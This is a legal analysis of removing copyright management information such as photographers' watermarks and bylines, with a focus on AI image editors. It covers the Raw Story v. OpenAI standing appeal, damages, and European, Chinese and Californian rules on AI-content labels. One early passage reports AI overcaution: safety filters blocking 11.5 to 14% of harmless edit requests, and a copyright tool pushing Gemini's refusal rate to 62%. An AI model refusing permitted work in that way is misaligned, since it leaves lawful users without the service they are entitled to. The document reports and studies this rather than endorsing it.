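A provider that advertises watermark removal is in the worst position, because a photographer can use its advertisements against it. Asking users whether they own the image would help such a provider a little, unless its advertisements made the expected answer obvious.

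### The cost to people with permission

A provider that always refuses also turns away people who may lawfully remove a mark. Suppose 600 of every 1,000 people who ask own the picture or have permission. Refusing everyone then prevents 400 unauthorised removals but turns away 600 lawful customers. The policies of Google, OpenAI and Adobe do not give the real proportion, so an outsider cannot tell which group is larger.

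Safety filters already block some harmless edits. In Yang and colleagues' test, Google's editor blocked 14.0% of harmless requests and OpenAI's blocked 11.5%, including requests to obscure the disturbing part of a picture. The rate for Google's editor fell to 3.6% on a separate set of everyday pictures, which suggests that many of the mistaken blocks involved innocent pictures on sensitive themes. Watermarked pictures would pose a similar problem for a copyright filter, because the mark is a warning sign even when its owner makes the request.

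Xu and colleagues found that models they had trained to respect copyright often rejected any material they were given. Their own tool, CopyGuard, looks for a copyright notice, searches the web for the work's copyright status if it finds none, and warns the model if the request seems risky. It raised Gemini 2.0's average refusal rate on works without a notice from about 1% to 62%. It refused none of the test requests to summarise or comment on protected works, and none involving works without copyright. The tests did not include customers with a licence to copy the work, whom a watermark filter would inconvenience most.

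How much a refusal harms legitimate users depends on the kind of mark. A stock agency normally gives a paying customer a clean file, so refusing to remove its watermark rarely harms anyone who has paid. Refusal does much more harm to a photographer who has lost her originals and has only marked copies, or to a family with a portrait from a studio that closed decades ago. Owning a print does not usually give the family the copyright, though, and it may have less authority to remove the studio's name than it thinks. A provider could refuse to remove agency watermarks with little harm to legitimate users and ask questions about other marks, but that would again protect the agencies better than the photographer.

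An editing tool can avoid some refusals by keeping the mark while making the other changes a customer wants. It can leave visible lettering untouched, but hidden watermarks are harder to keep because regenerating the whole picture may destroy them. *Are Watermarked Images Editable?* (2026) proposes SafeMark, a method for following editing instructions while preserving hidden watermarks. In its tests, a 100-bit watermark counts as detected if at least 63 bits match the original, which would happen with random bits about 1% of the time.

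An agency that knows which message to look for might still recognize a mark with 37 wrong bits, but a stranger might no longer be able to use it to identify the picture's owner. The agency could argue that the editor "altered" its CMI, since (b)(1) forbids alteration as well as removal. The provider would have a good argument on intent, because it built the editor to keep the mark.

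## Who can sue, and how much can they recover?

A plaintiff with good evidence of removal and knowledge can still lose at the outset for lack of standing. Federal courts may decide only real disputes, so a plaintiff must have suffered, or face, a concrete injury that the defendant caused and a court can remedy. Section 1203, which sets out the civil remedies for removing CMI, similarly limits claims to "any person injured" by a violation. It also directs them to federal court, so a plaintiff without standing there probably cannot sue in state court instead.

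Under the current test, which the Supreme Court set in *TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021), an injury must closely resemble a harm that American courts have traditionally recognised. In that case, a credit bureau had wrongly marked 8,185 people in its files as possible matches for names on a government list of terrorists and drug traffickers. The Court allowed damages over the false label only for the 1,853 people whose reports the bureau had sent to businesses. The bureau had handled the other files just as carelessly, but nobody outside the bureau had seen them.

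A training file without bylines raises the same difficulty, because the public may never see it.

### The dismissal of Raw Story's suit

The news sites Raw Story and AlterNet had published more than 400,000 articles and columns between them, according to Loeb & Loeb's *Raw Story Media, Inc. v. OpenAI, Inc* (2024). They sued OpenAI in February 2024, alleging that it had removed authors' names, titles and copyright notices from thousands of their articles to make training sets for ChatGPT. Their only claim was under section 1202(b)(1), for removal of copyright management information (CMI), though *US Appeals Court Reopens News Outlets' Copyright Suit Against OpenAI* (Patton, 2026) calls the case a copyright suit.

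Judge Colleen McMahon of the federal trial court in New York dismissed the suit that November. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Beats Raw Story Copyright, Training Lawsuit, for Now* (2024) reported her holding that removing CMI without disseminating the works was not a concrete injury. The publishers had compared their loss to copyright infringement, but McMahon rejected the comparison because section 1202 protects the information attached to a work, not the work itself. On her reading, someone can make any number of unauthorised copies without violating section 1202, as long as the CMI stays on.

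She also refused to consider an injunction because the publishers had not shown a substantial risk that ChatGPT would reproduce one of their articles. She thought the chance was remote, given how much text OpenAI had used.

The publishers then drafted a more detailed complaint that listed their articles found in two reconstructed training sets. McMahon would not let them file it because, in her view, they still alleged the same injury (Bloomberg Law's *Raw Story Denied Opportunity to Amend OpenAI Copyright Suit* (2025)). Later the same day, the case joined the other copyright suits against OpenAI before Judge Stein. In his ruling in the newspapers' cases (U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York (2025)), Stein found that those plaintiffs did have standing to sue over the removal of CMI.

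Raw Story asked Stein to reconsider the dismissal, pointing out that every other set of plaintiffs in the joined cases had survived the same challenge. He declined because the publishers could appeal instead, which they did in July 2025.

### What is the injury?

The publishers offered several answers on appeal, and OpenAI's *Brief of Defendants-Appellees* (2025) disputes each one. The most ambitious was that removing CMI is an injury in itself, much like infringement. A copyright owner can sue over an infringing copy without proving lost sales, because courts have long treated infringement as an invasion of property. OpenAI accepted that rule but denied that anybody owns a right to keep CMI attached, because the Copyright Act's list of exclusive rights does not include the integrity of CMI. OpenAI also relied on the words "any person injured" in section 1203. Only the owner of an exclusive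 right can sue for infringement, but others can sue under section 1203, which suggests that Congress was not giving copyright owners a new property right.

Judge Rakoff had already rejected this kind of argument in The Intercept's suit. According to Loeb & Loeb's *Intercept Media Inc. v. OpenAI Inc* (2025), he reasoned that section 1202 protects the same incentives to create as ordinary copyright, so violating it causes the same kind of harm even though the right is fairly new. OpenAI replied that damage to incentives is a reason to pass a law, not an injury to a particular publisher. That reply has some force, since it is hard to believe that a Raw Story reporter wrote less because a file on OpenAI's servers lacked her name, particularly if she did not know about the file.

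The publishers also compared their claim to unjust enrichment, the old rule that a person must give back a benefit gained unfairly at someone else's expense. They alleged that OpenAI saved computing power by training on articles without CMI. McMahon had asked what the publishers lost from this saving, and they had no good answer.

The publishers' most practical theory was that OpenAI had copied the articles without permission. OpenAI replied that removing the CMI could not have caused the downloads because, by the publishers' own account, it had downloaded each article first. It argued that the removal did not cause any later copying either.

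### The Second Circuit revives the case

A Second Circuit panel heard the appeal on 18 March 2026. Keller (2026) reported in *2nd Circ. Judge Unimpressed By OpenAI's IP Suit Stance* that one judge was surprised that OpenAI's lawyer could not explain whether the company's system duplicated articles while removing their CMI.

On 4 December the court vacated the dismissal by two votes to one. According to *US Appeals Court Revives Raw Story's Copyright Case Against OpenAI* (Faisal, 2026), Judge Richard Wesley wrote that the publishers had standing because they had plausibly alleged that the removal process, text extraction, itself involved making unauthorised copies of their articles. Raw Story (2026) reported that the court regarded the alleged copying as a traditionally recognised form of infringement and ordered the trial court to let the publishers amend their complaint.

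Judge Dennis Jacobs dissented, arguing that the publishers would have suffered the same alleged harm if the CMI had stayed attached. His vote was hard to predict from the hearing, where he and Wesley both asked OpenAI's lawyer highly sceptical questions, according to Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *OpenAI faces skeptical Second Circuit panel in Raw Story Media appeal* (2026).

The two judges seem to differ over which conduct must cause the injury. Wesley is right if that conduct is the extraction, which produces a new copy and omits the byline in a single operation. Jacobs is right if it is only the omission, because an extractor that kept every byline would have copied just as much. Under the Supreme Court's usual formula, the injury must be traceable to the defendant's "allegedly unlawful conduct", but the formula does not specify how finely a judge should divide that conduct. Wesley's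 reading is more natural here, since the publishers accuse OpenAI of running the extractor, and nobody can run it without making the copy. But Jacobs has identified something odd about the result, since an injury from copying allows a claim that is not about copying.

The ruling also makes it risky for developers to argue that extraction creates a new file instead of removing anything from the old one, because they would come close to admitting they made the copy that gives the plaintiff standing.

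The court left for "another day" whether removing CMI is an injury on its own. That question would matter if a company deleted the author fields from a file it was entitled to have, without making another copy. It might also matter if a court later found that OpenAI's copying was fair use. Plaintiffs have to prove standing with evidence as a case goes on, not just allege it, so OpenAI could then argue that without infringement the publishers no longer had an injury. The publishers would answer that a judge should not decide the merits of the case when ruling on standing.

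### A risk of injury in *Doe v. GitHub*

In September 2026, the Ninth Circuit found on different grounds that the programmers who sued over Copilot had standing. They had plausibly alleged "a substantial risk of injury", according to the court staff's summary of Miller's opinion. They still lost because Copilot had not removed anything from an existing copy.

The programmers' injury was mostly the risk that Copilot would later give somebody their code without their names. McMahon had considered a similar risk for Raw Story and thought it remote. The two results are compatible because the programmers' complaint had examples of Copilot reproducing their own code almost word for word, while the news sites took their examples from other publishers' lawsuits.

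In *TransUnion*, the Supreme Court accepted that a person who faces a sufficiently likely and imminent harm can ask for an injunction to prevent it, but held that the risk alone does not normally justify damages. A programmer whose only claim is about what Copilot might do in the future might therefore have standing to ask for a change to the product but not for $2,500 in damages. *Doe* does not settle whether training causes an injury that gives programmers standing, because the panel refused to consider their argument about inputs.

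### Standing in the editing case

The wedding photographer can establish standing far more easily. Her customer avoided buying the clean files, so she lost a sale, which is a traditional injury. The editor also copied her picture, and if the customer posts it, the public sees it without her name. She would probably have standing even under McMahon's test.

Jacobs's objection does not defeat her claim either. If her name had stayed across the bride's dress, the customer would still have had to pay for a picture she could frame. Removing the name caused the loss, whereas removing a byline from a training file may make no difference to anybody.

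Standing is harder to show when the customer has paid for the photograph. Suppose a customer with a full licence uses an AI editor to brighten the sky, and the editor removes the photographer's metadata. The photographer has been paid, and the customer was allowed to make the copy. The photographer would need to show some other harm, such as a lost fee from a magazine that found the picture, could not tell whom to pay and printed it for free.

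People who do not own the copyright may also be able to sue. A picture agency with a non-exclusive licence cannot bring an infringement claim, but it loses its fee when somebody removes the watermark from a preview instead of buying the picture. That loss could make the agency a "person injured" under section 1203, though it would still have to show that its watermark contained copyright management information (CMI).

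### What a court can order

A plaintiff who wins can choose between actual and statutory damages at any time before final judgment. Actual damages cover her losses, plus any profits the violator made from the violation that are not already counted in those losses. Statutory damages are between $2,500 and $25,000 for each violation of section 1202, and she can recover them without proving any loss beyond the injury that gave her standing.

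For small claims, statutory damages can far exceed actual damages and profits. If the photographer sells clean files at $40 each and the customer stripped 30 previews, her lost sales come to $1,200. The provider's profit from that customer might be part of one month's subscription. Statutory damages for 30 violations would be between $75,000 and $750,000.

The court can triple an award if the defendant commits another violation within three years after a final judgment against it. The court can also reduce an award, even to zero, if the defendant had no reason to know it was breaking the law, and must reduce it to zero if such a defendant is a nonprofit library, archive or educational institution, or a public broadcaster.

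The judge may order the losing side to pay the winner's legal fees. A photographer with a weak claim therefore risks having to pay the provider's lawyers, whose fees could be many times what she hoped to recover.

A court can also issue an injunction against further violations, but not a prior restraint on protected speech. For an editing tool, the injunction might require preserving metadata or no longer removing a particular photographer's mark. In a final judgment, the court can order the modification or destruction of a "device or product involved in the violation".

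In their proposed complaint, Raw Story and AlterNet asked the court to use that power to destroy every GPT model and training set that included their articles without CMI. A training set made by stripping bylines is fairly clearly involved in the violation. A model trained on it is harder to classify, because the removal was finished before training began. Even if a model qualifies, the order is discretionary, and a judge would probably hesitate to destroy a product with hundreds of millions of users over a few thousand articles when money or a cleaned-up training set could remedy the violation. The request is still useful as leverage in settlement talks.

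### Why owners without a registration use section 1202

A work has copyright in the United States without registration, but the owner of an American work must register it with the US Copyright Office before suing for infringement. Under section 412, owners who register only after the infringement began generally cannot get statutory damages or legal fees for it, unless they registered within three months of publication. Section 1203 contains neither condition.

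Raw Story and AlterNet had never registered their articles. OpenAI's brief slightly overstates the obstacle by arguing that they therefore "cannot" claim infringement, since they could register now and sue. But they would have to prove what the copying cost them, and the price of one old news article in a training set may be tiny. Under Section 1202, they could instead recover at least $2,500 per violation.

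Registration was also a burden for news sites. Raw Story publishes 40 to 60 articles a day, and the Copyright Office did not offer group registration for frequently updated news websites until July 2024, five months after the publishers sued.

Few photographers register the copyright in their wedding photos before posting previews, so one who sues for infringement may recover $1,200 and no legal fees. Without a claim under section 1202, she would struggle to find a lawyer.

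Congress applied section 412's registration rule to infringement claims and did not repeat it in section 1203, so an owner who sues over a missing credit can get statutory damages without meeting that rule. Critics can fairly object that this lets owners avoid a rule Congress wrote to encourage registration, and that the rule has little effect if they can recover statutory damages for nearly the same conduct. But Congress also required these owners to prove knowledge, which an infringement claim does not require.

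### What counts as one violation?

Section 1203 sets statutory damages for each violation but does not define "violation." For copyright infringement, the owner gets a single award per work, however many copies the defendant made, and all the parts of a compilation count as one work. Awards under section 1202 have no such limit, so the total depends heavily on how a court counts violations.

*McClatchey v. Associated Press*, decided by a federal trial court in Pennsylvania in 2007, is the best-known ruling on how to count violations. Valencia McClatchey had photographed the smoke cloud after United Flight 93 crashed near her home on 11 September 2001. She alleged that the news agency sent her picture to its subscribers without her copyright notice, and she sought damages for each of the more than one thousand subscribers that received it. The court held that the agency had committed at most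 one violation, because it had distributed the picture once. It doubted that Congress meant an award to grow with the number of recipients regardless of what the defendant had done.

The rule is sensible for one picture and many recipients, but it does not settle what happens when one operation affects many pictures. Suppose a company strips the credits from 1,000 photographs and passes them on. These are the totals under four ways of counting:

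| What the court counts | Violations | At $2,500 each | At $25,000 each |
|---|---|---|---|
| The whole batch as one act | 1 | $2,500 | $25,000 |
| Each photograph | 1,000 | $2.5 million | $25 million |
| Each photograph twice, for removal and for distribution | 2,000 | $5 million | $50 million |
| Each photograph for each of 20 recipients | 20,000 | $50 million | $500 million |

*McClatchey* rules out the last row if the company sent each picture to all 20 recipients at once. A defendant could try to extend the case to the first row by arguing that an engineer ran one script on one afternoon. That seems wrong for removal, because Section 1202(b)(1) protects "any" CMI, each photograph has its own, and automating the work should not cut a company's damages by 99.9%. Counting each photograph once is the most natural reading. The third row is possible because removal and distribution are separate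 prohibitions, though a judge may be reluctant to award damages twice for what was really one plan.

The provider of an AI editor that removes watermarks from 1,000 previews for 1,000 customers has an even weaker argument for the first row, because the editor carries out each request separately.

The sums are even larger for training sets. If each of the 6,484 Intercept addresses in WebText held one article, and OpenAI unlawfully removed CMI from all of them, the minimum award to this one mid-sized news outlet would be about $16.2 million and the maximum about $162 million. A defendant could invoke a 1919 Supreme Court ruling that the Constitution forbids statutory penalties wholly out of proportion to the offence. But that test is demanding, and it is hard to argue that the minimum is excessive when Congress chose it.

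OpenAI warns that these awards might "far outpace" the $30,000 per work available for ordinary infringement. That can happen only if there are several violations per work, because the maximum for each violation is $25,000. The comparison in OpenAI's brief also leaves out the $150,000 per work that a court can award for wilful infringement.

### The Elvis Presley lyrics suit

An October 2026 suit shows how the two kinds of damages may combine. The copyright owners of 274 songs recorded by Elvis Presley sued Anthropic for nearly $50 million, according to Law360's *Anthropic Pilfered Elvis Presley Songs To Train AI, Suit Says*. They allege that the company trained on the lyrics, stripped identifying information from them and enabled Claude to generate infringing text.

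The figure is consistent with the statutory maximum for one wilful infringement ($150,000) and one CMI violation ($25,000) per song. At $175,000 per song, the total for 274 songs is $47.95 million. A second CMI violation per song would bring the total to $54.8 million, which is too high. The close match makes it likely that the owners calculated the figure this way, but does not prove it.

On that calculation, infringement accounts for $41.1 million and CMI violations for $6.85 million, about a seventh of the total. Section 1202 adds modestly to a much larger infringement claim for owners who registered in time, but it is Raw Story's entire case.

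The owners are very unlikely to recover the maximum on every song. At the minimum of $750 for each infringement and $2,500 for each CMI violation, the same 274 songs would bring in $890,500, more than three-quarters of it from section 1202. The CMI claim therefore makes up a larger share of the damages when a jury thinks the defendant did little wrong.

### Criminal penalties

Section 1204 makes it a crime to violate section 1202 wilfully and for commercial advantage or private financial gain. A first offence carries a fine of up to $500,000, up to five years in prison, or both. The limits double for later offences. Public broadcasters and nonprofit libraries, archives and educational institutions are exempt. Prosecutors have five years to bring a case.

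Only the government can prosecute, so the photographer cannot bring criminal charges herself. Among AI companies, the most likely target would be one that sells watermark removal to people it knows are stealing stock pictures. A company whose general editor loses metadata by accident does not come close to meeting the standard for criminal liability.

The customer arguably acted for "financial gain", because the Copyright Act defines the term to include receiving anything of value, and she got wedding pictures she would otherwise have had to buy. In a case involving only $1,200 worth of photographs, a prosecutor would still have to prove beyond reasonable doubt that she acted wilfully and actually knew that removing the name would help an infringement.

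## What do other countries' laws and the new laws on AI labels add?

In the United States, an owner who never registered a work can still get statutory damages under section 1202. British and European owners have less need for a separate claim over the removal of their name, because they can sue for ordinary infringement without registering anything. They still have one, because the WIPO treaty behind section 1202 also led the European Union and Britain to protect rights information. Those laws are more than twenty years old and do not mention AI. China, California and the EU have more recently made rules for a different kind of mark, the label showing that AI made or changed a picture.

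### Rights information in the EU and Britain

Article 7 of the European Union's *Directive 2001/29/EC* (2001), usually called the Information Society Directive, sets out what each member state's law must prohibit. Britain, then a member, implemented the directive in 2003 by adding section 296ZG to the UK Parliament's *Copyright, Designs and Patents Act 1988* (1988).

| | EU, Article 7 | UK, section 296ZG |
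|---|---|---|
| Acts forbidden | Removing or altering electronic rights information; distributing, importing for distribution, broadcasting or making available works that have lost it | Removing or altering it; distributing, importing for distribution or communicating to the public copies that have lost it |
| Knowledge about the mark | Acts knowingly and without authority | The same |
| Knowledge about infringement | Knows, or has reasonable grounds to know | Knows, or has reason to believe |
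| Who may sue | Left to national law, but affected rightholders must be able to seek damages or an injunction | The copyright owner, an exclusive licensee, and whoever issues or communicates the work to the public |
| Supplying a removal tool | Not covered | Not covered |

Section 1202(b)(1) requires intentional removal, while both European texts require only that the defendant act "knowingly". The European standard would make it easier to sue over software that drops metadata as a side effect, since the company would only have to know about the loss. The photographer would still have to connect the loss to an infringement, and the claims against CoreLogic and Shiji failed for lack of that connection.

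The European texts also cover public galleries more clearly. The American clause on stripped copies does not mention public display, but Article 7 covers making a work available to the public and section 296ZG covers communicating it to the public. Under either provision, a provider that knowingly left the clean wedding preview in an online gallery could not defend itself by saying it had only shown the picture on a screen.

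In other respects the protection is narrower. It covers only electronic information, so the credit in *Murphy*, which *New Jersey Monthly* printed in the margin of its page, would probably not qualify. The information must also come from the copyright owner or another rightholder. The wedding photographer's own lettering meets that test, but a credit that a newspaper adds to a freelance's picture might not, unless the freelance supplied the details. Neither text forbids *false* information, so neither would have helped Getty Images with the distorted watermarks over which it won in London under trade mark law.

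A British website that publishes a photograph under licence can sue over the removal of its watermark or attribution even if the website owns no part of the copyright. However, the remedies are the same as for ordinary copyright infringement, with no minimum award per violation. A photographer who lost $1,200 in sales might recover little more than that, although the court can award extra damages for flagrant infringement.

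An injunction may help the photographer more than damages. Article 8(3) of the directive requires member states to let rightholders seek injunctions against intermediaries whose services others use to infringe copyright, even if the intermediary has done nothing wrong. If a court treated a hosted AI editor as an intermediary, she could ask for an order protecting her mark without proving what the provider knew. She would have to rely on the customer's unauthorised copy, because Article 8(3) mentions copyright infringement but not the loss of a name. It is also doubtful whether a company whose model redraws the picture is merely an intermediary.

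### When the credit decides whether a use is lawful

Credit also matters more under European law because the directive lets member states permit quotation, some teaching and research uses, and some press uses on condition that the user names the source and the author, unless that is impossible. American fair use has no such condition. Suppose a critic asks an AI tool to pull a long passage from a novel for a review, and the tool leaves out the author's name. In the United States, the review may well be fair use anyway. If so, on Judge Chhabria's reasoning in *Kadrey*, omitting the name does not assist any infringement. In a country that has adopted the European condition, publishing the passage without the name can turn an otherwise lawful quotation into an infringement.

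This does not automatically make the provider liable, since it must still have removed the information knowingly. But a provider that knows its tool drops authors' names from quotations would have trouble arguing that the omission is legally harmless.

For training data, Chhabria's argument works in Europe too if an exception covers the copying. In 2024 the Hamburg Regional Court ruled for LAION, a nonprofit that publishes image datasets, which had downloaded a watermarked preview of a photograph from a picture agency's website. The court applied the exception for text and data mining in scientific research, and the dispute was about the copy, not the watermark. A separate exception covers commercial developers, but owners can opt out of it by reserving their rights, in machine-readable form for works online. A reservation attached to a file is information about the terms of use. A company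 that deleted it and passed the file to another developer could therefore face a fairly strong claim under Article 7, because the second developer might copy the work believing that the exception applied.

France and Germany also give authors a moral right to have their names on their work, even if no other right has been infringed. A photographer who objects only to the loss of credit can rely on this right, whereas section 1202 does not cover that complaint. Britain has a similar right, but authors generally have to assert it first.

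Neither European text helps much against the seller of a watermark remover. Article 6(2) of the directive bans devices and services for getting around effective technological measures, using tests much like those in section 1201, but Article 7 contains no similar ban. British courts have also been cautious about holding makers of copying equipment liable. In *CBS v. Amstrad* (1988), four years after the American ruling on Betamax, the House of Lords refused to hold a manufacturer liable for selling a twin cassette deck that customers could use to copy records.

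### Is a "made by AI" mark copyright information?

Google's SynthID alters the pixels of a generated picture by amounts too small to notice, in a pattern that Google's detector can recognise. Other marks are visible, such as the diamond that Gemini puts in a corner or the logo that a video generator prints over a clip. A person who removes either kind of mark may mislead the public about where the picture or clip came from, but it is much less clear that they violate section 1202.

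The first difficulty is that a signal meaning only "Google's model made this" fits no category in the definition of CMI. Google's name is not the owner's name, because neither Google nor OpenAI claims to own what its users generate. British and EU law reach the same result more directly, because the information must come from a rightholder, and a company that labels a customer's picture usually is not one.

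A plaintiff's best argument would rely on a unique identifier. Section 1202(c) covers "other information identifying the work", and a number unique to one picture arguably identifies it, much as an ISBN identifies a book. A defendant would reply that the number identifies a file in a company's log, and that Congress had catalogues and licences in mind. The plaintiff's argument is stronger if anybody can look up the number and find the work. If only the provider can read it, *Emmerich* gives the defendant some support, because Higginson asked what a mark communicates to readers.

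A logo printed beside the user's account name is another close case. The account name may identify the author if the user contributed enough to be the author. But section 1202 excludes personally identifying information about a user of a work, so a court would have to decide whether this person was the author or a user.

The second difficulty is that the picture may have no copyright to infringe. In *Thaler v. Perlmutter* (2025), the federal appeals court in Washington held that American copyright requires a human author, and the Copyright Office considers that writing a prompt is generally not enough to make someone the author. If someone generates a picture of a castle from a one-sentence prompt and deletes the SynthID signal, the deletion may therefore not help anyone infringe copyright. In Britain, however, the 1988 Act gives copyright in some computer-generated works to whoever made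 the arrangements for them, though the government has considered abolishing this rule.

An edited photograph does not have the second problem. Suppose the wedding customer's clean preview comes back with a hidden AI mark, and she removes that too so the picture will pass for the studio's original. The photographer owns the copyright in most of what the picture shows, and removing the AI mark helps to hide the infringement. The claim would then depend only on whether the mark counts as CMI.

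### Content Credentials

Content Credentials can carry both kinds of information, so no single answer applies to all of them. They follow a technical standard from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), whose members include Adobe, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. A camera or program attaches a signed record to a file. The record may list the device, the edits, any use of AI, the creator's name and the terms of use. The signature is mathematically bound to the file's contents, so software can detect later changes to the picture or the record.

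The C2PA standard makes changes evident, but its metadata can still be removed, according to the technology news site TechInformed. "Durable" credentials add a hidden watermark or a fingerprint of the picture, which software can use to find another copy of the metadata in a database after the file has lost its own.

The creator's name and licence terms in such a record are CMI, just as they are in any other metadata field. An entry that reads only "edited with generative AI" probably is not. A tool that deletes the whole record removes both, and the photographer can sue over the removal of her name without proving anything about the AI entry. A claim based only on the signature would be weaker, because the signature identifies whoever vouches for the record, often a software company or a camera maker, who may not be the copyright owner.

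The C2PA standard lets an AI editing tool write a new record that lists the original photograph as an ingredient and includes the original's credentials, so the tool doesn't have to either keep an outdated record or delete it. A photographer can use this as evidence if a provider says that preserving names was impractical, but it does not prove that the provider expected infringement.

### China's ban on removal and on tools

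China has gone furthest to prevent removal. The Chinese central government's *Measures for Labeling of AI-Generated Synthetic Content* (2025), in effect since 1 September 2025, require AI services to put hidden labels in the metadata of everything they generate, giving the provider's name or code and a reference number. Where content might confuse the public, services must also add a visible or audible label. Platforms must check uploads for the hidden label and warn viewers.

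Article 10 forbids organisations and individuals to "maliciously" delete, alter, fabricate or conceal these labels, or to supply tools or services that help others do so. The measures do not define malice or specify what the supplier of a tool has to know. The word "maliciously" presumably excludes someone who loses a label by accident, and it may exclude a designer with an honest reason for wanting an unlabelled picture. The maker of a general photo editor therefore faces less risk than a seller who promises to get AI videos past a platform's checks, but the text leaves much to the regulators.

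Article 9 gives users a lawful way to get output without the visible label. A service may supply it if its contract explains the user's duties, and the service must keep logs for at least six months. According to the Oxford China Policy Lab's study *Labelling AI-Generated Content in China*, the hidden label must still stay in the file. ByteDance's Dreamina offers the exemption as a paid feature, so only free users' pictures carry the visible label.

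Xinhua's *China's AI content-labelling rules tame risks* (2026) reports that the main AI services labelled more than 150 billion items in the rules' first four months. The internet regulator later ordered platforms to remove more than 13,000 accounts and 543,000 items for missing labels, Li reported in February in *China cracks down on unlabeled AI content on Weibo, Douyin* (2026).

The ban on tools has had less visible success. Xinhua's reporters found openly advertised removal services, the cheapest at 9.9 yuan, or about $1.40. OCPL found others on the shopping site Taobao and free programs on GitHub. The regulator has moved against some sellers. One reason for the limited success may be that Article 13 sets no penalties of its own and refers to other laws and rules. The experts Xinhua consulted wanted the consequences made clearer.

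Article 10 protects only the labels that the measures require. A photographer whose name disappears from a preview would have to rely on China's Copyright Law, which protects rights information separately.

### California's duties for providers and platforms

California regulates the companies that make and spread AI content, but not the people who remove its labels. The *California AI Transparency Act* (2024) requires providers to put a hidden disclosure in the images, video and audio that their systems create. As far as is feasible, the disclosure must give the provider's name, the system and its version, the time and date, and a unique identifier. It must also be permanent or "extraordinarily difficult to remove", where technically feasible. Providers must offer a free tool that reads the disclosure.

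The Act has changed three times since. The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 853* (2025) postponed its start to 2 August 2026 and added duties for other businesses. From 1 January 2027, social networks, search engines and similar platforms with more than two million monthly users must show people the provenance data in what they distribute, and must not knowingly strip certain kinds of it. Duties for camera makers begin in 2028. SB 1000 amended the Act again and took effect on enactment, on 30 September 2026. Morrison Foerster's *California Revamps AI Transparency Requirements* (2026) explains that SB 1000 removed the threshold of one million monthly users, so the Act now applies to anyone who produces a generative system that the public can use in California. While the bill was pending, Morgan Lewis (2026) reported that it would also abolish the option of a visible label and cut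 the time for revoking a non-compliant licensee's rights from 96 hours to 72.

A small website that uses a generative model to paint over photographers' names is a generative AI system, so under the lower threshold it may now have to mark its pictures as AI output. However, nothing in the Act requires it to keep the photographer's name.

The rule for platforms has the same gap. It protects digital signatures and "system provenance data", which the 2025 act defines as data that nobody could reasonably associate with a particular user, so it does not cover a photographer's name in an ordinary metadata field. A second act of 30 September, AB 2713, revised the platforms' duties before they began. According to the text reproduced by CalMatters (2026), a nonprofit news organisation, the act extends the ban on stripping to files that users download, but adds that platforms need not maintain or display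 personal information. A social network could apparently keep the entry "edited with AI" and drop the photographer's name.

Even so, the wedding photographer could use a hidden disclosure to identify the tool that produced a clean copy of her preview, and she might then use a court order to connect the identifier to the customer's account. She could not enforce the Act herself, because only the attorney general and city or county lawyers can seek its penalty of $5,000 per violation. Each day counts as a new violation, so a provider that ignored the Act for 30 days would owe at least $150,000.

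The May 2025 version of California's AB 853 would have prohibited software and online services "designed for the primary purpose of removing latent disclosures", according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *California AI Transparency Act* (2025), but the enacted text does not contain that clause. From 2027, the law forbids websites that host downloadable models from knowingly offering a system that does not add the required disclosures. That could keep some removal tools off those sites, but only for failing to label their own output.

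### Article 50 and the editing exemption

The European Union's AI Act imposes a similar duty. Article 50 requires providers of generative systems to mark their output in a form that machines can read and detect, and requires those who publish deepfakes to disclose them. The rules took effect at the start of August 2026, along with California's. *California, European Union Enact Laws Requiring Embedded Data on AI-Generated Images* (Maxwell, 2026) reports that State Senator Josh Becker, who wrote the California act, worked with EU lawmakers on the subject. The California State Senate's *California's Landmark AI Transparency Law Took Effect August 1* quotes the academics who led work on the EU's code of practice as calling the two sets of marking rules "aligned."

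The code is voluntary and describes how a company can meet the duty. OCPL notes that the code covers error rates, human work that detectors wrongly flag as AI, and whether marks survive changes to a file, but sets no numerical thresholds. Article 50 itself does not forbid members of the public from removing a mark, and it does not ban removal tools.

The duty to mark may not apply to some editors, because it excludes systems that assist with standard editing or do not substantially alter the user's input or its meaning. The provider of an editor that fills in a patch of lawn behind the photographer's name could argue that the picture still shows the same couple in the same place. The photographer would answer that erasing the owner's name substantially changes a preview, which is meant to show the picture without giving away a clean copy. The provider's argument seems stronger, since the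 AI Act is meant to keep people from mistaking synthetic pictures for real ones, and this picture is still a true record of the wedding.

California's legislators considered a more specific approach. An earlier draft described in the California State Assembly's *SB 1000* listed minor edits such as cropping, resizing, sharpening and converting a file to another format, but did not include painting over lettering.

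### The COPIED Act

A proposed American law would connect AI labels with copyright owners' interests more directly. Senators Maria Cantwell, Marsha Blackburn and Martin Heinrich introduced the Content Origin Protection and Integrity from Edited and Deepfaked Media Act, or COPIED Act, in July 2024 and again in April 2025. It would require generative AI tools to let users attach provenance information, and would forbid anyone from knowingly removing that information to further an unfair or deceptive commercial practice. Large platforms could remove it only for limited security research. Companies would also need the owner's consent to train AI on works that carry such information.

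Unlike section 1202, the bill does not require a link to copyright infringement. A seller who removed an AI label from a fake product photograph to deceive buyers could violate it even if nobody owned the copyright in the picture. The wedding customer might escape liability, because keeping a clean picture for her own wall is unlikely to count as a commercial practice. If the current Congress does not pass the bill before it ends on 3 January 2027, supporters will have to introduce it again.

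The table compares the three laws with the bill as they stood in early December 2026.

| | Mark protected | Who is bound | Knowledge required | Removal tools | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| China, 2025 measures | Visible and hidden AI labels | AI services, app stores, platforms, users; the removal ban covers everyone | Malice for removal, not defined | Banned if they help malicious removal | Set by other laws and rules |
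| California, AI Transparency Act | Hidden AI disclosures; system provenance data and signatures on platforms | AI providers and their licensees; platforms and model hosts from 2027; camera makers from 2028 | Platforms must not *knowingly* strip; hosts must not *knowingly* offer non-compliant systems | No ban | $5,000 per violation, with each day a new one |
| EU, AI Act, Article 50 | Machine-readable AI marks; notices on deepfakes | AI providers and those who use the systems professionally | None specified for the duty to mark | No ban | Up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover |
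| US, COPIED Act (proposed) | Provenance information, for AI output and for owners' works | AI tool makers, platforms, anyone who removes it | Knowing removal to further an unfair or deceptive practice; none for platforms | No separate ban | Federal and state enforcement; owners could also sue |

### Should the law ban removal tools?

Supporters of a ban can argue that individual users are hard to find. Thousands of people may buy the same cheap remover and use it at home, where neither a photographer nor a regulator will see them. The seller is easier to find because it has a website, a payment account and often an advertisement that describes the product's purpose. In the United States, *Cox* has strengthened this argument, because a photographer can no longer establish contributory infringement by showing that the seller knew what its customers were doing. A ban would also protect companies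 that pay to develop durable marks from competitors who profit by erasing them.

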